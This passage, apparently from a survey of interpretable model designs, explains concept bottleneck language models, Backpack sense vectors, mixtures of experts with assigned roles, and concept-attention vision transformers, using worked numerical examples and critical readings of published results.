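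In a further test, the researchers trained a chatbot with four named neurons. Two detect whether the user's request is benign or harmful, and two control whether the answer is benign or toxic. The detection neurons were 99.96% accurate, and changing the answer neurons had the intended effect 91% of the time. Users set the answer neurons by hand, so anyone with access to them can also make the chatbot more toxic.

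### A protein model with 718 named concepts

Proteins are chains of amino acids, and a language model can treat each amino acid as a token. In *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design*, Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) trained such models from scratch with 718 named concepts. The models learn to fill in hidden amino acids and have between 24 million and 3 billion parameters.

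Most of the concepts come from a protein database:

| Type of concept | Number |
|---|---|
| Part of the cell | 162 |
| Protein cluster | 159 |
| Biological process | 140 |
| Molecular function | 106 |
| Taxonomic group | 101 |
| Organism | 36 |
| Property calculated from the sequence, such as electric charge | 14 |

A transformer processes the incomplete protein. The concept layer predicts a value ĉᵢ for each concept from a vector that summarises the whole chain, then multiplies ĉᵢ by a learned vector eᵢ to give a named vector for that concept. A separate layer produces an unnamed vector hₜ for each amino acid. A linear layer combines the named vectors with hₜ to predict the missing amino acid. Since eᵢ does not depend on the protein, a concept pushes the prediction towards the same amino acids in every protein, as a named neuron does in Sun and colleagues' model.

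The loss has three parts:

token loss + α × (average of (cᵢ − ĉᵢ)²) + β × (average of |cos(z, hₜ)|).

The token loss covers the hidden amino acids. The concept loss compares predicted concept values with true ones and skips any missing from the database. The orthogonality loss replaces the adversary and penalises cosine similarity between z, which contains all the named vectors, and the unnamed vector at each position.

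Orthogonal vectors can still carry the same information. If the named vector is (c, 0) and the unnamed one is (0, c), their cosine similarity is zero, but both contain c. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that some concept information can remain in the unnamed part and that better methods are needed. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the report on the model Steerling-8B, traces the use of an unnamed channel with an orthogonality loss to earlier generative models.

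Ismail and colleagues also guard against concept leakage. During training, they give the final layer the true concept values instead of the predicted ones, so the concept layer can't pass it any other information.

### Changing a protein's properties

The 14 calculated properties are a good test of control because the researchers can recalculate them after each change instead of relying on a classifier. For each property, they took the 10,000 proteins with the lowest values and tried to raise those values, then took the 10,000 with the highest and tried to lower them. They hid 5% of the amino acids, set the concept to its maximum or minimum, and had the model fill in the hidden amino acids.

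The property moved in the intended direction almost every time. The bottleneck model's accuracy was more than 15 percentage points higher than that of two comparison models that received the concepts as extra input, and its average change was three times as large. When the researchers tried to change electric charge and how strongly the protein repels water, one after the other, both moved in the intended direction 94% of the time, compared with 60% for the next-best model and about 25% expected by chance.

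Part of the bottleneck model's advantage over one comparison model comes from the choice of amino acids to hide. Ismail and colleagues used gradients to find the amino acids that most opposed the intended change, but for that comparison model, amino acids were hidden at random. In a small test with the bottleneck model, hiding the amino acids chosen by gradients had twice the effect of hiding them at random. Gradients were also used for the other comparison model, so comparing against it is the fairer test of the architecture.

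Changing one property also changed others, mostly in the way these properties correlate in real proteins. Larger models predicted proteins better but were no easier to control.

The weights of the final layer provide a partial check on the concept names. The concept "aromaticity" measures the share of three amino acids (phenylalanine, tyrosine and tryptophan), and its weights for all three are high. The weights for "molecular weight" are less convincing because the one for tryptophan, the heaviest amino acid, is negative. The researchers suspect a bias in the data.

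They also trained a model with a deliberate fault in the aromaticity values. Its weights from that concept were almost zero, and steering with the concept failed. A user can therefore spot some broken concepts from the weights before trying to use them. A large weight is weaker evidence that a concept works as named, because it may reflect a correlation in the data.

The researchers tested control over only a few of the 718 concepts. Steering is harder to check for the 704 database concepts because they cannot be calculated from the sequence. For two of these, "rice" and "human", the researchers set the concept's value to ten times its maximum and gave the model proteins from other species. A classifier assigned most of the resulting proteins to the chosen species.

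They also redesigned siltuximab, an antibody used as a medicine, to make it repel water less. With at most five changes to the sequence, the bottleneck model reduced water repellence more than every comparison method except one, a model trained specifically for that purpose. They evaluated the new antibodies using computer predictions of their structure and properties.

### Projecting a hidden state onto concepts

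Both designs put the named units directly before the output, whereas *Concept Layers* (Bidusa and Markovitch, 2025) puts them between two layers of an already trained transformer. The added layer computes the hidden vector's similarity to each concept in a list, then rebuilds a hidden vector from those similarities for the next layer.

Each concept's direction comes from running its name or a description of it through the lower part of the network and scaling the result to length 1. These directions form the rows of a matrix M. For a hidden vector h, the concept values are Mh, and the rebuilt vector is M⁺Mh, where M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M, the closest thing to an inverse that a non-square matrix has.

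Suppose h = (3, 4, 2), with "sport" at (1, 0, 0) and "economy" at (0.6, 0.8, 0):

| Intervention | Value for sport | Value for economy | Rebuilt vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5 | (3, 4, 0) |
| Halve economy | 3 | 2.5 | (3, 0.875, 0) |
| Set economy to zero | 3 | 0 | (3, −2.25, 0) |

The third number disappears because neither concept points in that direction. Because the concepts overlap, "sport" contributes 1.8 to the value for economy in the last row, so the layer has to make the second number negative to bring that value to zero while keeping sport at 3. Setting a concept to zero can therefore both remove it and move the hidden vector away from it in other directions.

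Since there is no unsupervised channel, the upper part of the network has to adapt to the missing information. In a step they call "welding", Bidusa and Markovitch freeze the lower part so that the concept directions keep their meaning, and train the upper part to reproduce the original network's hidden vectors.

The concepts come from a search of Wikipedia's categories, starting from the most general. The search favours a subcategory when the texts' similarity to it varies more than their similarity to its parent. For Yelp, the resulting 100 concepts include "Food and drink", "Nightlife" and "Economy", but also "Potato museums" and "Entertainment in Chennai". Evidently, a category can separate the texts well even if restaurant reviews don't discuss it.

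The test network was a small sentence encoder with six layers and a hidden vector of 384 numbers. With a concept layer before the last transformer layer, classifiers built on its output had almost the same accuracy as before, and they agreed with the original on 94% to 99% of predictions. This shows that the 100 directions together preserve what the classifiers need. It is little evidence for the individual names, because the rebuilt vector depends only on the space that the directions span, and any other 100 directions spanning that space would give exactly the same output.

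The names matter only when someone reads or changes a concept value. Bidusa and Markovitch reduced the "Economy" value in the Yelp model, and some negative reviews that complained about prices became positive. They give a few examples but don't report how often this worked or how many other reviews changed.

Concept Layers are a borderline case of assignment. The researchers fix the named directions before building the layer into the model, but they don't use labels to enforce what the names mean. So "Economy" means whatever the lower part of the network already computes for that word.

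### Where the names apply

The AG News generator has four named neurons. Its backbone, Llama 3 8B, has 1,024 attention heads and more than 450,000 feed-forward neurons, none of them named. Training changes the backbone so that its final vector suits the concept layer, but it does not determine which heads or neurons detect sport.

For the prompt about the late goal, the design explains the last step, in which the "sport" neuron had a value of 10 and added 0.5 to the logit of "team". The design does not explain why the value was 10. Two models with identical final-layer weights might have backbones that respond to different things, one to the word "goal" and the other to a phrase that happens to be common in one news agency's sports stories.

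Watching the activation change from word to word helps a little. On one review, Sun and colleagues show the sentiment neurons staying neutral at "zero" and turning strongly positive at "zero complaints". The model evidently takes the phrase into account, but the display doesn't show which heads combined the two words. Finding those heads would require the same search as in any other trained transformer.

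Concept Layers can go deeper into the network, but then there are unlabelled layers on both sides. In the sentence encoder, a user can read the value for "Economy" before the last transformer layer. That layer's attention heads and feed-forward neurons then process the rebuilt vector, so, unlike in Sun and colleagues' model, no single weight gives the effect of "Economy" on the output.

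## Do sense vectors and experts take the roles they are given?

Naming a row of neurons just before the output leaves most of a language model unnamed. Backpack language models and mixtures of experts divide more of the model into separate parts. In Backpacks and most mixtures of experts, the parts develop roles during ordinary training and researchers name them afterwards, but in a few mixtures of experts, researchers choose the roles first and use labels to enforce them.

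### Why a sense always pushes the same way

In an ordinary transformer, the vector for a word changes with its context at every layer, so an edit that works in one sentence may do something else in the next. Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, wanted parts that one could edit once, with a predictable effect everywhere. Their model has k sense vectors for each word x in its vocabulary, C(x)₁ to C(x)ₖ, and these depend on nothing but the word. In most of their experiments k is 16. At position i, the model adds up the senses of all the words so far:

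oᵢ = sum over words j and senses ℓ of α[ℓ, i, j] × C(xⱼ)ℓ.

The weights α come from an ordinary transformer that reads the text. They are non-negative, and for each sense number, their sum over the words is one. A matrix E then converts oᵢ into a logit for every token.

Since E is linear, applying it to the sum gives the same result as applying it to each sense vector and adding up the results. Each sense vector therefore amounts to a fixed list of token scores, and the context decides only how much of the list to add. Suppose that one sense of "nurse" scores 2 for "she" and −1 for "he":

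| Weight in this context | Added to "she" | Added to "he" | Odds of "she" against "he" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | unchanged |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 1.35 times as high |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 4.5 times as high |

A context can silence this sense, but no context can make it favour "he".

A Backpack avoids one problem raised in the dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's output, because the vectors it weights contain no information about the rest of the text. Hewitt and colleagues point out that a single attention layer applied directly to word vectors is a Backpack. Their model keeps the weighted vectors as simple as in that one-layer case but computes the weights with a deep network.

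The difficulty of interpreting a Backpack lies in the deep network that weights the sense vectors. In the largest model this network has 124 million parameters, and nothing in the design explains why it gave a sense of "nurse" a weight of 0.5 in one sentence and 0.1 in another. Hewitt and colleagues say plainly that Backpacks are not inherently interpretable, and that they believe no architecture is.

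### Naming the senses of "science"

Hewitt and colleagues trained their models on web pages with the ordinary next-token loss. They supplied no labels for the senses, and looked only afterwards at which tokens each one promotes. For "science", five of the sixteen look like this:

| Sense of "science" | Some of the tokens it promotes most |
|---|---|
| 3 | fiction, literacy, denial |
| 7 | replication, citation, Hubble |
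| 8 | clones, experiments, rats |
| 9 | religion, religions |
| 10 | settled, settle |

A sense reflects whatever helps to predict the words around "science", rather than the meanings a dictionary would list. "Fiction" appears because "science fiction" is a common phrase, and "settled" presumably because people argue about whether the science is settled.

Some sense vectors play a similar role across many words. Sense 12 promotes related words, such as "delicious" for "tasty". Sense 3 tends to promote a likely next word, such as "cutter" for "pizza", and sense 14 promotes the objects of verbs, such as "bridges" for "build". Hewitt and colleagues came up with these descriptions, but human similarity ratings give some support for two of them. When words were compared by a single sense, sense 12 matched the ratings better on a general list of word pairs (a rank correlation of 0.52, against 0.50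 for sense 14), while sense 14 did better on a list of verb pairs (0.50 against 0.47). The researchers suspect that the roles are consistent across words because one feed-forward network computes the sense vectors of all words.

A sense's role is only partly consistent across words. Sense 10 promotes a pronoun for many professions, but it promotes "settled" for "science", so the name "gender" would fit sense 10 of "nurse" but not sense 10 in general. The model has about 800,000 sense vectors, 16 for each of about 50,000 tokens, and naming them reliably would require checking them more or less word by word. Even then, the lists of top tokens would give only a partial view, because every sense adds to the score of every token.

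### Turning down the gender sense

Hewitt and colleagues found the pronoun sense by inspection, in words such as "nurse", "CEO" and "teacher". To test whether weakening this sense would reduce gender stereotyping, they wrote prompts that contain one profession and call for a pronoun, such as "My CEO said that". For each prompt, they divided the probability of the likelier pronoun ("he" or "she") by that of the other, then averaged these ratios across prompts, so a model without bias would score 1.

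The unmodified Backpack scored 4.34. Setting sense 10 of the profession to zero lowered the score to 2.88, removing 44% of the excess over 1. Tuning the amount of removal separately for each profession lowered it to 2.16, removing 65% of the excess. An ordinary transformer started at 7.02 and still scored 6.72 after the researchers removed the difference between "he" and "she" from the profession's input vector. This edit is a fairly weak baseline, because later layers can recover the stereotype from what remains of the vector. The researchers have no strong explanation for why the Backpack was less biased to begin with.

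More than half of the excess survives when sense 10 is removed. Some of it may come from the profession word's other fifteen senses. Some may also come from the weights, which the edit doesn't change. The transformer that computes them still receives "CEO" as input, and it could then put more weight on a sense of "said" or "that" that happens to promote "he". The model would then favour the stereotype even though no sense vector meant "male CEO". The fixed vectors make each contribution easy to read, but a word can also affect the prediction by changing the weights on other words.

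The same model allowed two other kinds of edit. For topic control, Hewitt and colleagues gave extra weight to senses that promote words like "sports". This steered the text at least as strongly as an older gradient-based method applied to a transformer, although the unmodified transformer scored higher than the Backpack on an automatic measure of text quality. They also replaced the direction for "Apple" with the direction for "HP" in every sense of "MacBook". In one continuation, HP introduced a computer in 2014 and planned new machines with Intel processors. They present this second edit as a proof of concept and report a few samples but no success rate.

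### Training senses with labelled examples

*Model Editing with Canonical Examples* (2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, trains sense vectors on labelled examples, each a short statement of what the model should or should not write, such as a country and its capital. The method selects a few sense vectors for each statement and fine-tunes only those. This places a chosen fact in a small, known set of vectors, but the procedure picks them, so a person still doesn't decide in advance that, for example, sense 5 will hold capitals.

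Translations offer another kind of label. Cruz, Adelani and Aji (2026), in *Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation*, started from an English Backpack and adapted it to Estonian, Indonesian, Swahili and Turkish. For each sentence they averaged the words' sense mixtures into one vector. If s is the similarity between a sentence and its translation, the loss is

−log( exp(s/τ) / sum of exp(s′/τ) ),

where s′ runs over the similarities to all the candidate sentences in the batch, including the translation, and τ sets how sharply the loss separates them. Further terms align the transformer's context vectors and keep the model fluent in the new language.

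This label marks two sentences as having the same meaning but doesn't specify what each sense vector should represent. The loss depends on the sum of a word's weighted sense vectors, so sense 3 and sense 7 of a Turkish word could be swapped without changing the loss. Cruz and colleagues state that Backpack senses are continuous, not "discrete, interpretable categories".

Cruz and colleagues did check whether the senses of a word keep their arrangement in the new language, by comparing which senses lie close together in English and in translation. The correlation was between 0.25 and 0.30, compared with 0.16 to 0.21 for a control Backpack that had only continued training on the target language. The gain over the control is consistent across the four languages. They consider moderate values a good sign, since a perfect match would suggest that the model had copied English. Still, a correlation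 of 0.3 is low enough that a sense could have one role in English and a different one in Swahili.

### Adding senses to a finished model

Cruz and Aji (2026), in *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces*, object that a Backpack has to be trained as one from the start. When they tried to convert an ordinary language model, SmolLM2-360M, its predictions became far worse, even when they froze all the original layers.

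Their explanation is geometric. A converted model must express each final hidden vector as a mixture of sense vectors. Across 10,000 final hidden vectors from the original model, the 32 most important directions, one for each sense in their design, covered 84.9% of the variation. Covering 95% took 287 directions. They acknowledge that this does not prove conversion is impossible, because different words have different sense vectors, so a long text supplies many more than 32 directions.

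Their alternative, ACROS, leaves the original model frozen and adds the senses beside it:

H = B + g × M,

where B is the model's own hidden vector, M is a Backpack-style mixture of senses, and g is a learned number that starts at zero. The new model therefore begins as an exact copy of the old one.

ACROS trains its sense vectors without sense labels. They learn to predict the next word and to stay close to the original model's predictions, with a small penalty when two senses of a word point in similar directions. ACROS uses dictionary definitions only in the tests. For "article", the learned senses include one near "published", one near "newspaper" and "press", and one near "ruling" and "judiciary".

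The first test was to pick the right dictionary meaning of a word in context. Cruz and Aji compared how strongly each sense was active on the word with how strongly it was active on each definition, and chose the closest match. This gave an F1 score of 64.95, slightly below the 65.2 from always choosing the first meaning in the dictionary. With the same matching method, the model's ordinary hidden vectors scored 63.75, so the senses add about one point. Systems trained on labelled meanings reach 79.

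In the second test, Cruz and Aji tried to steer the model by strengthening one sense of a word by a fifth. They checked whether this raised the probability of substitutes that people had suggested for the word in context, such as "story" or "piece" for "article". The substitutes became more likely in 89.8% of 5,161 cases when the model's own top predictions guided the choice of sense, compared with 50.6% for a random sense. However, the average effect was tiny and would raise a probability of 10% to about 10.01%.

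Cruz and Aji argue that senses steer more precisely than ordinary hidden numbers. With the best choice of each, editing a hidden number changed the substitutes' probability 6.2 times as much as editing a sense, but disturbed the whole distribution of next words 31 times as much, as measured by KL divergence. These results favour the senses less than they appear to, because for changes this small, the shift in the substitutes' probability grows in proportion to the strength of the edit, while KL divergence grows roughly with its square, and 6.2 squared is about 38. Someone who weakened the hidden-number edit until it moved the substitutes only as much as the sense edit could therefore expect about the same disturbance. Senses do have the advantage that a user can look up sense 14 of "article", for example, and find something readable there.

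### Experts that find their own roles

In most mixture-of-experts models, the router learns its choices from the next-token loss. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested whether the experts divide the work into recognisable subjects, as people often assume. They used Command A+, an open model with 218 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer. Eight of the experts process each token, along with one that is always on.

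They recorded which experts the router chose for six kinds of text. For each kind, they grouped the 16 experts that the router favoured most disproportionately into a family. Before blocking any experts, they registered what each family should do. They then blocked one family at a time, so that the router had to choose other experts. A family counted as a module if blocking it hurt its own kind of text more than blocking 16 random experts did, and hurt no other kind more than a third as much as its own.

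| Family | Rise in loss on its own text | Threshold from random experts | Worst rise elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general reasoning) |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | not applicable |

Only the Arabic family passed clearly. Blocking it raised perplexity on Arabic from 8.2 to 49. Spanish passed the one-third limit by only 0.002, and code missed it by 0.009. When Salomone and colleagues accounted for statistical uncertainty, only Arabic still passed, and this held when they repeated the experiment on a full-precision version of the model.

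The other conclusions depended on the measurement. Spanish looked like a clean module on one collection of texts, but on another, blocking the Spanish family also damaged Arabic. Mathematics looked separate when the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to correct solutions. When the model had to solve problems, blocking the mathematics family also lowered its score on a general reasoning test, although that result comes from only 25 mathematics problems and 80 general ones. Blocking the code family made no difference on 60 programming problems, but it clearly made code harder for the model to predict.

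Even the Arabic result is narrower than the word "module" suggests. The table compares languages only with languages and skills only with skills, so it doesn't show whether the Arabic family also helps with code. Salomone and colleagues suggest that Arabic separates easily because of its distinct script and vocabulary, but they leave open why it differs from the other languages they tried. They also ran a check on Qwen3-30B-A3B, where earlier work had found separate experts for languages and tasks, and found the same pattern. Because that pattern is about which experts the router chooses, it supports their way of finding families but provides little evidence about how sensitive the blocking test is.

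### Even traffic

Training usually includes a loss that spreads tokens evenly over the experts, because otherwise a router may send nearly every token to a few of them. An even spread doesn't show that the experts have specialised. If a router assigned tokens to two experts at random, each would get about half the tokens and learn the same mixture of law and medicine.

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Routing in Gradient Space*, fine-tuned models with eight experts on mixtures of five to eight text-classification tasks. For each expert, they calculated purity, the share of the expert's total gradient size that came from its dominant task. An expert that learned from only one task would have a purity of 1.

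| Training of the router | Variance of the load | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| Task loss only | 0.031 | 0.44 |
| With a load-balancing penalty | 0.010 | 0.44 |
| With a standard balancing loss for mixtures of experts | 0.008 | 0.44 |
| With their gradient-based objective | 0.015 | 0.56 |

Both balancing methods evened out the traffic and left purity where it was.

Their own method rewards the router for sending examples with similar gradients to the same expert. The reward for an expert is the squared length of the sum of its gradients, divided by its load. Suppose there are three gradients of length 1, where the first two have an inner product of 0.9 and the third has an inner product of 0.2 with each of them. Sending the first two to one expert and the third to another gives a total reward of (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9)/2 + 1 = 2.9. Either of the other pairings gives 2.2. Without the division by load,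 the reward would favour sending every example to one expert.

This makes experts specialise more without assigning any expert a named task. Li and colleagues note that two tasks with similar gradients may usefully share an expert. The average expert has a purity of 0.56, so a little under half of its gradient still comes from tasks other than its main one. The experiments cover only fine-tuning on English classification, so they don't show how experts divide the work in large-scale pretraining.

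Other researchers try to make models separate concepts from the start of training. Monet (2024) replaces the usual handful of experts in a layer with a vast number of tiny ones, in the hope that each will be monosemantic. TopK language models (2025) keep only the largest few entries of a hidden vector at chosen layers and set the rest to zero, which encourages the entries to respond to separate things. Neither method assigns concepts to parts in advance, so someone has to inspect an expert or an entry to find out what it does. A concept such as "service" may have a single part or be split across several.

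### One expert for each source of text

The most direct way to give an expert a role is to choose its inputs by a fixed rule instead of a learned router. In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) trained language models on text from eight sources: court opinions, medical papers, computer science papers, Reddit comments, Amazon reviews, general web pages and two collections of news. They replaced every feed-forward layer with eight experts, one for each source, and used a document's source to choose the expert. A court opinion passes only through the legal expert in each layer, so training on it doesn't update the other experts. All eight sources share the attention layers and word vectors.

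Here the label controls both the forward pass and the updates, whereas in gradient routing it controls only the updates. The rule is simple, but it requires a label for every training document.

The experts took their assigned roles. When Gururangan and colleagues ran each expert on text from all eight sources, the expert assigned to a source always did best on it. The medical expert did poorly on most other sources, while the experts for web pages and for one of the news collections transferred well, probably because those sources contain more varied text. Experts also tended to do better on sources that shared more word pairs with their own (a correlation of 0.40).

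A new text may come without a label. Gururangan and colleagues then let the experts' own predictions decide, using Bayes' rule:

p(source j | text so far) ∝ p(text so far | expert j) × p(source j).

If the medical and legal sources were equally likely beforehand, and the medical expert gives the text four times the probability the legal expert does, the medical expert gets a weight of 0.8 and the legal expert 0.2. The model mixes the experts' outputs in these proportions. For Reddit text, the weights were about 80% Reddit, 11% web pages and 8% news. For papers on COVID-19, a source the model had not trained on, it used the medical expert and both news experts. The weights therefore show readers what a text resembles, which a learned router doesn't do.

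To test removal, the researchers switched off one expert in their smallest model and compared it with a model that had trained without that source. The figures are perplexities on the source in question:

| Source | All experts | Its expert switched off | Never trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 |
| Computer science papers | 15.7 | 22.4 | 25.4 |
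| Amazon reviews | 20.5 | 39.0 | 43.0 |
| Web pages | 20.9 | 27.3 | 25.4 |
| Average of all eight | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 |

Switching off an expert removes most of what the model gained from its source, but in six of the eight cases the model still did better on that source than a model never trained on it. Some of the knowledge must have gone into the attention layers and word vectors, which every document can update, and Gururangan and colleagues warn that removing an expert does not guarantee forgetting. Selective gradient masking prevents this leakage by reserving an attention head as well. That method was also tested for relearning, which would be the obvious next step here, since training on a few medical papers might restore much of what the model lost with the expert.

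Adding a part disrupts the model less than removing one. To add a new source, the researchers copied the closest existing expert and trained only the copy. This left the old experts and shared layers unchanged, so the model can still do everything it did before.

Each DEMix expert is named for the source of its documents. A Reddit comment about a lawsuit goes to the Reddit expert, and a court opinion about surgery goes to the legal one. Each expert has to learn ordinary grammar as well as the style, vocabulary and subjects of its source, because the sources share no feed-forward layers. "Court opinions" is a fair description of the legal expert's training text, but that expert surely learned a lot of general English too. The design gives each source its own expert, and would do the same for topics only if someone sorted the training text by topic.

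### Four experts named after brain networks

In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) divided the layers of a pretrained language model into four experts, whose roles are kinds of thinking associated with networks in the human brain. The language expert corresponds to regions that process words, the logic expert to regions that become more active during difficult tasks, and the social expert to regions for understanding other people's thoughts. The world expert corresponds to the default mode network, which is active when people remember or imagine events.

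The project page for *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2026) describes three stages of training:

1. Train only the experts, on a small curated dataset that gives each one a first push towards its role.
2. Freeze the experts and train the router on the same data.
3. Fine-tune the whole model on a large set of ordinary instructions and answers.

DEMix keeps its experts tied to their labels throughout training. Here, by contrast, the curated data assigned the roles at the start, and the third stage, which uses far more text, could in principle have erased them.

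Judging by the routing, the experts seem to have kept their roles. In a one-billion-parameter model, arithmetic problems went mostly to the logic expert and texts about social situations mostly to the social expert. The language expert was active in the early layers for all kinds of text.

Ablation gives stronger evidence, at least for logic. Removing the logic expert greatly lowered scores on two sets of mathematics problems, while removing the social expert slightly raised them. If the experts had been interchangeable, the two removals should have had similar effects. In two broader collections of tasks, some groups depended on one expert and others drew on several. Salomone and colleagues cite this model as a case of clean modularity, which seems a little generous given the overlap. They did not apply their own test, which uses random experts and a limit on damage elsewhere, to this model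 or to DEMix.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also report that they could steer the model by sending tokens to a chosen expert, for example to favour social over logical reasoning. A user could also block experts in an ordinary mixture of experts, as Salomone and colleagues did, but would first have to find out what each expert does.

Neuroscientists locate the brain's language network by comparing activity on two sets of stimuli. AlKhamissi and colleagues also applied this kind of comparison to the units of their model, using tests for language, demanding tasks and reasoning about other minds, to see which experts contained the most selective units. An earlier version of the project page reports that the test for reasoning about other minds was an exception to the expected pattern, because it did not pick out units in the social expert. The researchers think the set of test stimuli was probably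 too small.

That may well be the reason. The social expert may also have learned to handle texts about people, with their dialogue and everyday vocabulary, while reasoning about what those people believe takes place partly elsewhere. The routing result fits both explanations, because texts about social situations would go to this expert either way. Researchers could distinguish between them by removing each expert and comparing the damage on pairs of stories with nearly the same words, only one of which requires the reader to track a false belief.

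## How are concepts tied to attention in vision transformers?

A mixture of experts can keep concepts separate by giving them different weights. Another option is to give each concept its own vector and let the input attend to it. This suits images because an annotator can mark where an attribute such as "black wing" is visible.

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. For example, a 224 by 224 pixel photograph gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The patches pass through ordinary attention and feed-forward layers, called the backbone, and a small classifier then turns the resulting vectors into a logit for each class.

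### Patches that attend to concepts

Rigotti, Miksovic and colleagues (2022), in *Attention-based Interpretability with Concept Transformers*, replaced this final classifier with a module that holds one learned vector per concept. Each patch supplies a query, and each concept supplies a key and a value. The weight of patch p on concept c is

A[p, c] = softmax over concepts of (q_p · k_c / √d),

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. For each patch, the weights on all concepts add up to one. Averaging A[p, c] over the patches gives the concept's relevance score, γ_c, and the logit for class i is a weighted sum of these scores:

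logit_i = γ₁β[1, i] + γ₂β[2, i] + γ₃β[3, i] + …

Here β[c, i] is the push that concept c's value vector gives to class i. It is the same for every image.

The labels form a second table, H, which records the concepts that each patch should attend to. Training minimises

classification loss + λ × (sum over patches and concepts of (A[p, c] − H[p, c])²).

In the Concept Transformer, the value vectors come from the concepts, so the image can affect the predicted class only through the attention weights. Strubell and colleagues used a similar loss to train a head to find syntactic parents, but its value vectors came from the sentence and could carry any information about the parent word.

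### One bird, three attributes

Scarlet tanagers are red with black wings, while summer tanagers are red all over. Suppose that a photograph of a scarlet tanager has only four patches, and that the model knows three concepts:

| Patch | Red body | Black wing | Pale beak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Back | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Wing | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Beak | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
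| Average (γ) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

If the target for the wing patch is 1 on "black wing" and 0 on the others, that row adds 0.2² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.14 to the attention loss. With invented values for β, the logits are:

| Concept | γ | β, scarlet | β, summer | Added to scarlet | Added to summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red body | 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Black wing | 0.3 | 6 | −2 | 1.8 | −0.6 |
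| Pale beak | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Logit | | | | 4.0 | 2.1 |

If these are the only two species, the model gives the scarlet tanager a probability of 87%. Setting the score for "black wing" to zero changes the logits to 2.2 and 2.7, and the probability drops to 38%. The real model made this kind of mistake on a photograph of a scarlet tanager whose black parts were not fully visible. The module did not attend to "black wing", and the model predicted "summer tanager".

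Each patch's attention weights sum to one across the concepts, so the score for "black wings" depends on how many patches the wing covers and on which other concepts receive attention from those patches. A score of 0.3 therefore does not mean there is a 30% probability that the bird has black wings.

### Faithful by construction

Rigotti and colleagues call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its decision. They intend the attention labels to make the explanation plausible and the additive formula to make it faithful.

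They prove that if a concept favours one class more than any other, setting its score to zero always lowers the probability of that class. In the example, this is true of "black wing". "Pale beak" favours both species equally, so the proof does not apply to it, and removing it leaves both probabilities unchanged.

This guarantee covers only the step from the concept scores to the class, not the backbone, which does most of the computation. By the last layer, the backbone's attention has mixed information between patches, so the vector at the wing may also describe the head or the background. If the backbone recognised the species from the head and the module then put a high weight on "black wing", the explanation would still meet the proof's definition of faithful. Jain and Wallace found a similar problem in recurrent networks.

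The proof also assumes a single attention head, whereas Rigotti and colleagues used several in their experiments. In a standard multi-head layer, each head has its own β, but their published code averages the attention over heads before reporting it. Suppose "black wing" has a β of 6 in the first of two heads and 0 in the second. If its attention score is 0.6 in the first head and 0 in the second, the concept adds 3.6 to the logit. If the scores are swapped, it adds nothing, yet the reported average is 0.3 in both cases. The averaged scores are therefore a less exact account of the decision than one would expect from the formula.

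The bird experiments used CUB, the collection of 11,788 photographs on which Koh and colleagues had tested their bottleneck. The experiments used 108 of CUB's 312 attributes, leaving out those too rare to describe a species reliably. One module handled attributes with a location, such as wing colour, and a second module, which reads a summary of the image, handled attributes of the whole bird, such as its shape.

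To test whether attention picked out useful parts of a photograph, they began with an empty image and added patches in order of each patch's highest attention weight on any concept. The chance of recognising the bird reached half its maximum after 34 patches, compared with 60 in random order. This shows that the weights are related to the decision, but random order is easy to beat. A method that ranked patches of bird above patches of sky would probably beat it, even if it confused wings with beaks.

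In a more specific check, recolouring a cardinal from red to blue in one photograph moved the model's attention from "red forehead" to "blue forehead" and changed its prediction to indigo bunting.

A third dataset, aPY, contains everyday objects with attributes such as "wheel" and "furry". Adding the attention loss with λ = 5 reduced the mean squared difference between attention and labels from 0.246 to 0.060. The names evidently depend on the labels, since the same module distributes its attention differently when trained only to classify objects.

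### Concepts of different sizes

All patches in a vision transformer are the same size, but a beak may cover one patch and a wing thirty. Convolutional networks handle this more naturally because they build maps of an image at several resolutions. Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2025), in *ASCENT-ViT*, therefore added a small convolutional network to the Concept Transformer's design. The model processes an image in four steps:

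1. The backbone turns the image into patch vectors.
2. The convolutional network produces maps at 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32 of the original resolution. For a 224-pixel image, these have 28 × 28, 14 × 14 and 7 × 7 cells.
3. Each patch collects information from a few points in every map. The model learns where these points lie relative to the patch and how much weight each one gets, a technique known as deformable attention. It adds the result to the patch vector.
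4. The enriched patches attend to the concepts, much as in the Concept Transformer.

For concepts with a location in the image, training penalises the difference between the model's attention and the annotated regions. Concepts without a location have their own attention matrix, and the model adds the logits from the two kinds of concept.

Sinha and colleagues measured localization on three datasets. CUB supplied locations for its bird attributes. AWA2 has 37,322 pictures of 50 kinds of animal, labelled with attributes but not regions, so the researchers had a segmentation model, Segment Anything 2, draw the regions for ten selected attributes. KITS consists of kidney scans, from which they took 10,000 images with regions for kidney, tumour and cyst. The baseline is their own version of the Concept Transformer module on the same backbones:

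| Backbone | CUB: annotated pixels found | AWA2: annotated pixels found | KITS: all pixels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 82.3% → 83.9% | 64.0% → 64.1% | 91.9% → 92.3% |
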